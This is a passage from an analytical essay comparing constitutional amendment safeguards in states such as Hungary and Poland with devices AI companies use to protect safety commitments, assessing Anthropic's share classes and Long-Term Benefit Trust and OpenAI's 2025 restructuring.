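The package of changes that Facebook put to a user vote in December 2012 included ending user voting. About 88 per cent of voters opposed the package. The result would have been binding only if about 450 times as many people had voted, so Facebook treated the vote as advice and went ahead.

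Facebook said that the system had encouraged many comments rather than good ones. This was partly true, because privacy campaigners had urged people to post identical comments to reach 7,000. It is also hard to see how the company could have run a global service if a small group could force a vote on every change. But it could have replaced the vote with something workable, such as a panel of randomly chosen users with a binding say, and it chose question-and-answer sessions instead.

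The rule was weak from the start because the 30 per cent requirement applied to blocking a change, so everyone who didn't vote in effect helped management. The wording stayed the same, but 30 per cent meant five times as many people in 2012 as in 2009.

States set such thresholds too. Hungary's Fundamental Law made a referendum valid only if more than half of the electorate cast valid votes. Orbán's 2016 referendum against EU migrant quotas fell short of this threshold, although almost everyone who cast a valid vote supported his position.

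### Meta's Oversight Board and Google's pledge on weapons

Facebook, now Meta, later created a stronger check, the Oversight Board, which has decided appeals about individual posts since 2020. Meta funds it through a trust whose money the company can't take back, and promised to obey the board's decisions on those posts. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Meta can decline them.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigration and gender. Meta's Oversight Board did not make these decisions. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside the company's regular procedure, and asked Meta to assess their effects on human rights.

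Meta did not breach its agreement with the Oversight Board when it weakened its rules, because it had never given the board power over its policies. It also did not dismiss members or cut their funding. The board kept some influence because it still applied international human rights standards to the posts it reviewed, but it had to start from the weaker rules. Andy Hall's proposed review board for AI companies is modeled on the Oversight Board, and would have the same weakness if it could judge releases only against a framework that the company alone could rewrite.

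In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

Google's practice seems to have changed before the text of its pledge did. While the pledge was in place, Google could argue that none of the cloud and AI services it was selling to armed forces was a weapon. Outsiders could not read the contracts, so they could not tell whether Google had breached the pledge or interpreted it narrowly. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted the workplace. Staff had been the only people able to defend the pledge, and the dismissals gave those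 who remained a new reason to keep quiet.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, it promised human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google explained in its announcement that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition, but did not draw attention to the list's removal. It had replaced a clear prohibition with a general principle that it would interpret itself.

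### Signs to watch for

Several of the signs below have innocent explanations. A company may replace a reviewer because the contract ended, or redefine a term because the old definition was wrong. The signs are more worrying in combination, especially if the company changes the amendment rule or the reviewers shortly before a commitment would become expensive to keep.

| Sign | In a state | In a company | What to check |
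|---|---|---|---|
| The amendment rule changes first | Fidesz repealed the four-fifths rule | Facebook ended user voting | The clause on amendments in each version, before the rest of the text |
| New people guard the rules | Poland's new majority filled disputed seats on the Tribunal | Investors or executives replace directors or reviewers, as in OpenAI's boardroom crisis of 2023 | Who appointed each member, and who left early |
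| Decisions bypass the guardian | Chávez's assembly sidelined Congress | Meta changed its policies without the Oversight Board | Major decisions that the reviewer never saw |
| Nobody can meet the threshold | Hungary required half the electorate to cast valid votes | Facebook required 30 per cent of users | How often anyone has met the threshold |
| Words take on new meanings | A captured court reinterprets the constitution | Companies redefine capability thresholds in their safety frameworks | Whether the latest model would have met the old definition |
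| Publication stops | Poland's government withheld a court ruling | xAI's yearly assessments lapsed | A calendar of promised reports |
| A weak text becomes hard to change | Fidesz put its policies into cardinal laws | A company entrenches its framework just after weakening it | Whether strengthening a rule is as hard as weakening it |

If a company publishes every version of its framework, a changed amendment rule is probably the easiest sign of erosion to see. Charter changes are also public, though xAI's loss of its public benefit status went largely unnoticed for more than a year.

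New guardians are harder to spot in a company than in a state. Poland's judges took office in public, and opposition politicians, journalists and foreign courts followed the dispute. A company can transfer its best safety evaluator to another team, cut the evaluators' computing power or let a reviewer's contract expire without telling anyone. Companies can also act much faster. Fidesz took three years to capture the Constitutional Court, but a board can dissolve a committee in one meeting.

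New interpretations of a safety framework are the hardest changes to detect because the people who apply it may adopt them in an internal memo or test protocol. Suppose the framework applies stricter safeguards to a model that gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon. Evaluators could raise the amount of help that counts as meaningful from a tenth to a third without changing the published sentence. A company could make such changes visible by publishing each interpretation with its date and its approver's name. Reviewers who leave should also be free to explain why publicly.

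Outsiders can't easily count the decisions that bypass a reviewer, because nobody publishes a list of them. The reviewer could be entitled to a yearly list of all releases and policy changes, including those outside its remit.

### When a company may change its mind

The comparison with Hungary or Poland is unfair to a company in some respects. Landau can call a constitutional change abusive because citizens are entitled to a democracy, and a leader who weakens it takes away their means of removing him. Nobody was entitled to Google's pledge on weapons before Google made it. A company may also change its strategy, respond to new evidence or decide that a promise was a mistake, and its shareholders may expect it to.

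Criticising every revision as an abuse could also lead companies to promise less. A company that had promised nothing would show no gap between its words and its conduct on Law and Versteeg's measure.

A company's critics have a better case when people relied on the promise, as Anthropic's critics argued in 2026, or when the company makes a change harder to notice or reverse.

Suppose two companies each drop the same promise not to release a model that can help with cyberattacks. One announces the change ninety days in advance, publishes its evidence, and keeps its outside reviewer, who reports how the next model performs against the old threshold. The other first replaces the reviewer, then redefines "help" as completing an entire attack without human assistance, and deletes the promise a year later, when it no longer restricts anything. Both act lawfully, and potential victims lose the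 same protection. But legislators, journalists and the operators of vulnerable systems have three months to respond to the first company's change, and may not learn about the second's until the model is on sale.

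## Sorting the constitutional devices that still work in a company

Constitutions use advance notice, outside reviewers and several other devices that a company could copy. Anyone negotiating with a company will rarely get them all, so it helps to know first how much effect they have in states, where strict amendment rules matter less than most people assume.

### How much amendment rules matter in states

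In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), the political scientist Donald Lutz studied amendments to the constitutions of all 50 American states since 1776, and then to 32 national constitutions. He scored the difficulty of each step in an amendment procedure and added up the scores. Countries amended their constitutions less often when the procedure was harder and more often when the constitution was longer.

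Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* applies a scoring system to about a hundred democracies, with higher scores for constitutions that are harder to amend. Hungary, where a single two-thirds vote is enough, scores 0.80. Germany needs two-thirds in each of two chambers and scores 1.60. The United States scores 5.10, second only to Micronesia.

Individual scores can mislead, though. Belgium and Japan both score 3.10, but Japan has never amended its 1947 constitution, while Belgium has amended its own so heavily that it went from a unitary state to a federal one. Switzerland has the third-highest score, yet its voters have approved more than twenty amendments since 2000.

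Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, two of the three scholars who found that easily amended constitutions last longer, later doubted whether amendment rules mattered much. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they proposed that each country has an amendment culture, a set of shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the amendment's subject. They had no direct measure of those attitudes, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the United States gets a rate of zero because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation.

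They then tried to predict the amendment rates of up to 790 constitutions from this measure, features of the amendment procedure, and other factors such as the length and age of the text. The previous constitution's rate was a better predictor than the procedural features, none of which had a statistically significant effect. Higher vote thresholds and a requirement to vote in more than one parliamentary session were associated with more amendments. Only a larger number of bodies that had to approve an amendment was associated with fewer, as expected.

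George Tsebelis, the critic of long constitutions, thinks this result comes from the method. In *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, he shows that most countries in his sample kept equally strict amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so a similar amendment rate before and after may reflect the rules. He also ran the same kind of analysis on invented data in which the rules had a known effect. In the results, the rules appeared irrelevant or had the wrong effect, and the previous amendment rate appeared more important than it was.

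His own test, in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), covers 94 democracies. He scores each country by adding together the majorities an amendment needs, so a simple majority in parliament followed by a referendum scores 1. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher had amendment rates about a third of a standard deviation lower on average. The correlation (−0.335) is very unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in amendment rates.

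Strict amendment rules kept amendments rare fairly reliably, but under loose rules some countries amended often and others hardly at all. For example, India and Spain have similarly flexible rules, yet India amends its constitution more than ten times as often, according to Blake, Cozza and colleagues (2023) in *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*. They think one reason may be that Indians trust their government more and join more groups, since political trust and civic activism were associated with more amendments across the democracies they studied. Britain has no special amendment procedure, but its politicians mostly show restraint about constitutional change.

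Most AI companies are at the loose end of this scale because their own leaders can rewrite their safety frameworks. Their habits therefore probably matter more than their rules, and they have rewritten the frameworks often so far. A stricter rule could still slow them down, and Ginsburg and Melton's results give slightly more support for adding another approving body than for raising a voting threshold.

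### Verdicts on nine devices

For each device, the table shows whether the people who can permit a weaker commitment would gain from it, and how the device holds up under mergers, secrecy and new technology. The last column rates how much force the device has after the repairs discussed below. "High" means that somebody who gains nothing from weakening the commitment can stop the company from weakening it. "Medium" means that the company can still weaken it, but more slowly or more visibly. "Low" means that management can weaken it with little trouble if investors agree.

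| Device | Who can permit a weaker commitment, and do they gain? | Can a merger or new owner avoid it? | Can outsiders see it used? | Does it block needed updates? | Force after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority vote | Shareholders, and most gain | Yes, unless it covers mergers | Yes, in a listed company | Sometimes | Low |
| Second body's consent | The body, which gains nothing if it has its own money | Yes, unless it covers mergers | Only if the body publishes decisions | Sometimes | High |
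| Unamendable clause | Nobody, on paper | Yes | They see the text, but not new readings of it | Yes | Low; medium as a fixed-term contract |
| Waiting period | The board, which often gains | Yes, a new board can drop it | Yes | Until it ends | Medium |
| Independent guardian | The board, unless a contract fixes the text | Yes, unless the new owner signs up | Only if the guardian may speak publicly | Rarely | High against breach, medium against revision |
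| Court or tribunal | The board, since judges apply the new text | Usually not, if the right is in a contract | Yes in court, seldom in arbitration | Only if the text is out of date | High against breach, low against revision |
| General purpose clause | Directors, who often gain | Yes | Hardly | No | Low |
| Scheduled review | The board, which often gains | Yes, a new board can drop it | If the company publishes it | No | Medium |
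| Publishing changes with reasons | The board, which often gains | Not where a law requires it | Yes | No | Medium |

**Supermajority votes** lose most of their force in a company because the voters are shareholders instead of citizens. Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a company with that structure required a two-thirds vote to weaken a safety commitment, founders who wanted to weaken it would need only a third of the remaining votes, and most of those voters would expect the change to raise the value of their shares. With an 80 per cent requirement, the founders would need three-fifths of the remaining votes. If they wanted to keep the commitment, their 50.1 per cent could block a change without any supermajority rule. The best fix is to give the vote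 to people who own no shares, but the rule then becomes a requirement for a second body's consent.

**A general purpose clause**, such as a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with the public good, is best suited to fast technological change because it mentions no particular technology. But it doesn't let outsiders hold directors directly accountable, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges. Giving an outside body a contractual right to sue would change little, because the duty is so broad.

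**Courts and tribunals** can be stronger for companies than for states, since a company cannot defy a judge as a government sometimes can. They need a claimant, though, and a company could supply one by signing a contract with an outside body and agreeing to publish any arbitration ruling. Fast technological change is also a problem, because a tribunal that had to apply outdated test scores would block releases for reasons that no longer mattered, giving the company a good excuse to abolish it. Similarly, *The Role of Constitutional Features in Judicial Review* (Brown, 2018) found that American state supreme courts strike down more state actions where the constitution is long and detailed or rarely updated. The tribunal should rule on the principle and leave the scores to technical reviewers.

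**An independent guardian** monitors the company continuously instead of waiting for a complaint. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Andy Hall says the company must not be able to fire the enforcer or rewrite its contract alone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shows how hard this condition is to meet. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes terms under which a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent.

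That account calls the stockholders' power a failsafe against the trustees, and the required supermajority grows over time. Some failsafe is reasonable because trustees can also go wrong, but this one belongs to investors, who are among the people the Trust is supposed to check. A better one would let an independent body, such as a court or the nominating organisations, replace trustees for misconduct. A guardian that the company cannot remove can stop it from breaching its commitments, but can stop it from revising them only if a contract specifies which version to apply.

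**Scheduled review** works differently in states than in companies. Fourteen American states ask voters at fixed intervals, usually every twenty years, whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. According to the political scientist John Dinan, the last full convention to result from such a vote was in Rhode Island nearly four decades ago. New Yorkers rejected a convention by about five to one in 2017. Voters can easily leave a constitution alone, but executives who review a rule that restricts them will usually find something to change.

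Regular reviews are still useful in a company because its tests go out of date quickly. A regular schedule also makes a change between reviews look suspicious. An outside reviewer should write the first draft and publish it before the board votes, and the company should not release new models while a review is overdue.

**Publishing changes with reasons** does not prevent any change by itself. But it is the hardest of the nine devices to escape, because California's law also binds a new owner that is a large developer of frontier models. The main fix is to publish changes before they take effect, with an outside reviewer's statement on whether they weaken the commitment.

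### Whether a waiting period is worth having

One objection to waiting periods is that they require little. Sweden's constitution is one of the easiest to amend on Lutz's scale (0.75, slightly less than Hungary's). Simple majorities are enough if an election falls between the two votes. Even the election may not make anyone reconsider. Greece also requires one, and Contiades and Fotiadou argue in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that it lengthens the process without influencing opinion much, because Greeks vote on parties and not on the proposed amendment. An AI company has no election, so executives could announce a change, ignore the complaints and proceed when the period ends.

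Hungary provides the best argument on the other side. Under Sweden's rule, Fidesz could not have completed any of its ten changes of 2010 until after the next election. It won that election too, in 2014, so it would probably have made the changes eventually. But judges, journalists and opposition parties would have had four years with the Constitutional Court's powers intact.

A company's waiting period would likewise give legislators time to hold a hearing and business customers time to find another supplier.

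On balance, a waiting period is worth having if it covers only changes that weaken a commitment and if the new rule does not apply to models already in training. The United States has a similar rule for congressional pay, under which a change takes effect only after the next House election. An AI company that had to release its next model under the old rule would gain much less by rewriting the rule at the last moment, but it could still correct the rule for later models.

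### Whether any clause should be unamendable

Some promises, such as a ban on helping people make biological weapons, hardly need updating. An unamendable ban would also protect the company's leaders from pressure, because investors in a funding round would have no reason to ask for a weaker commitment if nobody in the company had the power to grant it.

The company would find other ways round a permanent clause. Delaware law gives companies a general power to amend their charters, so a court might not enforce the clause, and a merger or closure could end it anyway. Even if the wording survived, its meaning might change. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) observes that American lawyers regard some old statutes, including the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, as almost impossible to amend. Courts have instead adapted that act by interpretation. In 2007 the Supreme Court overturned its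 own 1911 ruling that manufacturers automatically broke the law if they set minimum retail prices, although Congress had not changed the relevant words. A company's executives could similarly change the meaning of a word such as "helping" in an internal memo.

A charter clause that calls itself unamendable therefore has little force. A contract for a fixed term, say three years, would do better if it required two unconnected outside bodies to agree to any change. Nobody in the company could then grant investors the change they wanted, and the text would come up for renewal before it was badly out of date. The weakness of a fixed term is that the company could drop its promise on the day the contract expired. The American constitution protected the slave trade for a fixed term, and Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day it could, 1 January 1808. The company should have to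 announce at least a year before the contract expires whether it intends to renew.

### Whether a second body's veto does more good than harm

Requiring a second body's consent is the only device in the table with high force against revision, but critics have good reasons to distrust it. The body may know less than the company's researchers. It may refuse a sensible correction out of caution, or its members may come to depend on the company's goodwill. Its legal powers may also not be enough, as when OpenAI's board lost to the company's staff and investors in 2023.

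An outside body with a veto will sometimes block sound changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a company proposes ten changes that would loosen its rules, that six are sound corrections and four are retreats, and that the body judges each correctly 80% of the time. On average, it would block 3.2 retreats and 1.2 corrections. The veto is then worth having unless wrongly blocking a correction does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as letting a retreat through. It usually does much less harm, because the company can propose the correction again with better evidence.

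OpenAI's crisis is also less of a warning against letting a body veto revisions than it seems, because dismissing the chief executive threatened the staff's own jobs and savings. A body that refuses to approve a revision leaves the existing commitments in place, so staff have less reason to revolt against it. The body does need a contract it can enforce in court, in case the company makes the revision anyway.

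If the company may proceed whenever the body misses a deadline, it can overload the body with paperwork and wait. If the body's silence counts as refusal, a divided or understaffed body can block every correction. Treating silence as refusal is safer, provided that after thirty days the company can ask an independent arbitrator to decide. The company would then have to explain to an outsider why the weaker rule is justified.

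## A worked assessment of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are each overseen by an outside body. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Both act mainly by choosing directors, and neither has a general veto over changes to its company's safety framework. Choosing directors may keep a company close to its mission for decades without stopping it from abandoning a particular promise.

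### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It had divided its shares into five classes. The first three columns of the table are based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator.

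| Class | Holder | Votes | Influence on a change to the safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and founders and staff who own stock | One per share | Little, because the founders can outvote everyone else |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | Elects three of the seven directors who vote on the change |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | Elects three directors alone and nominates a fourth |
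| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None directly |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | None |

Only Classes A and N carry a financial stake in the company. Each founder owns roughly 240 million Class A shares, about 1.4 per cent of the company, which were worth some $25 billion at the end of the first day. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. They would still keep control, because the Class F share's votes do not depend on how much stock they own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

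The founders have one vote each in deciding how to use the Class F share, so four of them can settle most shareholder votes. If they can't form a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore leave the decision to investors.

Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a draft of the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. The founders will have enough votes to keep an expensive promise if they want to.

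The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of its competitors, not its investors, and that nobody forced it to. Protecting the founders from shareholders would not have saved a promise that the founders no longer thought wise.

### The seventh director

The trust fills three of the seven board seats on its own, and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control that committee, according to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

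Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, and the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on its nominating committee. The exemption therefore gives a founder a seat on the committee that limits the trust's majority.

Suppose executives propose to weaken a capability threshold and the seven-seat board votes. The three directors whom the founders elected need one more vote to pass the change. If the seventh director joins them, it passes four to three, and the trust cannot replace that director without the committee's consent. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote ties and the old threshold stays. A tie would also block a proposal to strengthen the policy.

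The seventh seat gives the trust some protection because the founders cannot fill it without a nomination from the trust. But the trust cannot block a revision on its own. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees cannot make the directors' everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors if they disagree with them.

The trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit notes. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that in November 2023, investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. The limit on the trust's power helps explain why he could say so. Because the trust cannot suddenly remove the chief executive, it is less alarming to investors and staff, but also less useful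 to outside beneficiaries if a chief executive breaks the rules.

### Who can take away the trust's powers

The early terms gave this power to stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, also from AI Lab Watch, later described the voting thresholds in the company's charter, which the newsletter had obtained from the state of Delaware.

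The charter offered two ways to change the trust's powers. One required, among other things, the consent of 50 per cent of the Series A preferred shares, which early investors held, and 75 per cent of the votes of the other voting preferred shares. The other required the consent of 85 per cent of all voting shares, excluding the trust's own. Holders of slightly more than 15 per cent of those shares could therefore block the second route but not the first.

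Zvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust under the listed company's terms. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which Anthropic hands out almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. According to Libnanews, the Class T share has its own amendment conditions, so the founders cannot change its terms with their 50.1 per cent of general votes alone.

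The change is an improvement in one respect, because outside investors, who have the most to gain from an early release, can no longer vote down the trust without the founders. But the founders run the company that the trust is supposed to check. The two groups who decide the vote both work at the company, and that matters more than the percentage the vote requires.

In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, staff had to threaten to resign to bring back their chief executive. At Anthropic, the same alliance of executives and staff could apparently defeat the guardian with a lawful vote. Employees who have pledged shares to charity may be more devoted to the mission than most shareholders, but they also know that their charities will receive more if the share price rises.

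### What happens when founders leave or somebody wants to buy

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Founder control would therefore last about eighteen months after the number of eligible founders fell below three. Class E shares expire when the company takes back the Class F share. Public investors would then elect the directors not chosen by the trust, and the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover.

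The trust's own share has no expiry date, so its position would be much stronger from then on. That point could be a long way off, since Dario Amodei is 43 and Daniela Amodei is 39. Models will probably reach the thresholds in today's safety policy while the founders are still in control.

Anthropic told investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. That helps against an unsolicited bid like the one for Twitter. It helps much less if the founders want to sell, because they hold a majority of the general votes and need the support of only one director besides their own three. Anyone checking the charter should look for whether the trust has a separate vote on mergers, including a merger with a subsidiary.

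Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone not bound by its mission. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to Reuters. That purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A new owner could sincerely pursue it and still replace every threshold in the safety policy.

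### How Anthropic's safety policy fares

The board only has to consult the trust, so four votes are enough to weaken the safety policy. The same four votes could remove the trust's veto over the choice of outside reviewers.

Anthropic's stock market listing has made its promises somewhat easier to enforce. Shareholders with $2 million of stock can now sue over the public benefit duty, although they will rarely win, and investors can sue over false statements in the prospectus. At the Nasdaq opening bell, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe.

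Amodei will judge what is necessary, and his statement contains no threshold that could show he was wrong. The statement is also hard to reconcile with Zvi's reading of the company's filing, which is that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A court asked to enforce the statement would probably treat it as an aspiration, and securities law would in any case compensate investors rather than the people harmed by an unsafe model.

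Outsiders are better placed to notice a breach at Anthropic than at most companies. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, says that the company has given six external researchers the same access to its systems as employees. The article also calls for independent auditors to check AI companies' safety controls, as they already check many companies' financial controls. Such audits would be valuable against breaches, but they would not stop a board from removing the controls being audited.

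Changes to a safety policy can go unnoticed even when the company publishes them. By May 2025 Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this on the day the company released a model under the stricter safeguards. The main list of versions did not explicitly mention the removal, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

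Somebody also has to act on what they notice. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Dario Amodei responded with an essay in which he called for an industry-wide slowdown and supported evaluators working inside AI companies. Most resignations have achieved less, but Amodei chose how to respond, and Coxon had no way to make him do more.

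The trust might struggle to keep up with the technology. One of its five seats is empty, and the others are held by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government. Zvi calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can judge whether executives are behaving honestly, but they would need their own technical staff to tell whether a new test is weaker than the old one. The empty seat could go to someone who has built such tests.

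### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI started as a charity in 2015 and set up a business in 2019 that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed the restructuring on 28 October.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. At the time, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent of it and Microsoft about 27 per cent, while staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

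Delaware's attorney general issued a statement that she did not object to the change, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding. These were the main safety terms:

| Undertaking | What it protects | Weak point for a specific safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | Control | Directors may still approve a weaker framework |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns | The mission | Directors can believe that a risky release serves the mission |
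| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a release, even if the framework's thresholds would permit it | Individual releases | The committee may choose not to use the power |
| The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings but is not one of its directors, and within a year at least one other Foundation director must also be off the company's board | Independence | Most Foundation directors may still sit on both boards |
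| The Delaware attorney general receives advance notice of major governance changes | Outside scrutiny | A new safety threshold may not count as one |

OpenAI argues that it needs enormous sums to pursue its mission, that investors will not supply them on unusual terms, and that the Foundation gains more money for charity as the company grows. The arrangement is easy to defend under charity law, because a wealthy foundation can pay for a great deal of medical research.

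The same stake makes the Foundation a worse judge of whether to delay a release. It has a claim on a quarter of OpenAI's profits, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in a product launch. The Foundation's directors may sincerely want the money for good causes and still be slow to accept evidence for a delay that would cost it billions.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who wrote *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* with Idan Reiter, objects to the structure for a different reason. Fortune (2026) reported that only three for-profit companies had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, and that one of these arrangements had failed spectacularly. Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion did not solve the underlying problem. If he is right, a guardian strong enough to protect a safety commitment may also be strong enough to provoke investors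 into fighting the guardian.

### How OpenAI's framework fares

OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework without the attorneys general, and it announced in August 2026 that it was doing so. This is less worrying than at Anthropic because OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release even if the framework permits it. The committee could still do so if OpenAI raised a threshold so that a dangerous model passed, or used its exception for rivals' releases.

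On paper, this is the best protection against revision at either company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, so it also has more technical knowledge than Anthropic's trust. Because the committee can judge each release, it can keep up with new models without anyone rewriting a threshold.

However, the undertakings do not require the committee to stop models that meet set criteria, so outsiders cannot show that it has failed in its duty. Its deliberations are private, so the public cannot tell whether management delayed a model by choice or because the committee insisted. Most of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board, so if the committee and the company disagreed, the committee's colleagues would be on both sides.

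The extent of the committee's power before a release is also unclear. The undertakings let it review how OpenAI develops models and require safeguards, but the strongest measure they include is halting a release. That power might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test.

Unlike Anthropic's shareholders, the attorneys general can act for the public, and they don't need to own shares to do so. Elon Musk's lawsuit failed because he sued too late, so it did not settle how far a donor could enforce the charity's purpose. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack may lead to court orders about testing without settling how strictly a court would enforce the 2025 undertakings.

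Selling OpenAI would require the cooperation of directors whom the Foundation appoints, and Delaware's attorney general should get advance notice of a change that large. The Foundation would also receive about a quarter of the price, or less if new investors had diluted its stake. In a merger, the surviving company would normally take over OpenAI's legal obligations. If OpenAI sold its models and other assets instead, the attorneys general would have to make the buyer accept the undertakings as a condition of the sale.

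### What each company could borrow

Anthropic's guardian is more disinterested, while OpenAI's has more power over releases. Each company could fix its own weakness without copying the other's whole structure.

Anthropic could require the trust's approval, rather than consultation, for any change that weakens its safety policy. The requirement should be in the charter, with a merger clause, because the board could delete it if it were only in the policy. The founders and employees could still overrule the trust, but they would have to vote openly. The requirement would be a small burden when Anthropic has good evidence for a change.

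OpenAI could publish the committee's reasons whenever the committee allows a release that an earlier version of the framework would have stopped. It could also promise the attorneys general ninety days' notice before weakening the framework. Companies rarely make such commitments voluntarily, but a settlement of California's current lawsuit with OpenAI could make both binding.

Even a law might not settle who controls changes to a company's safety framework. In an article on governance at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. A legal requirement would stop a company from abolishing such a committee, but the company could still change the rules around it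 unless the law also gave the committee a vote on the framework and barred executives from choosing its members.
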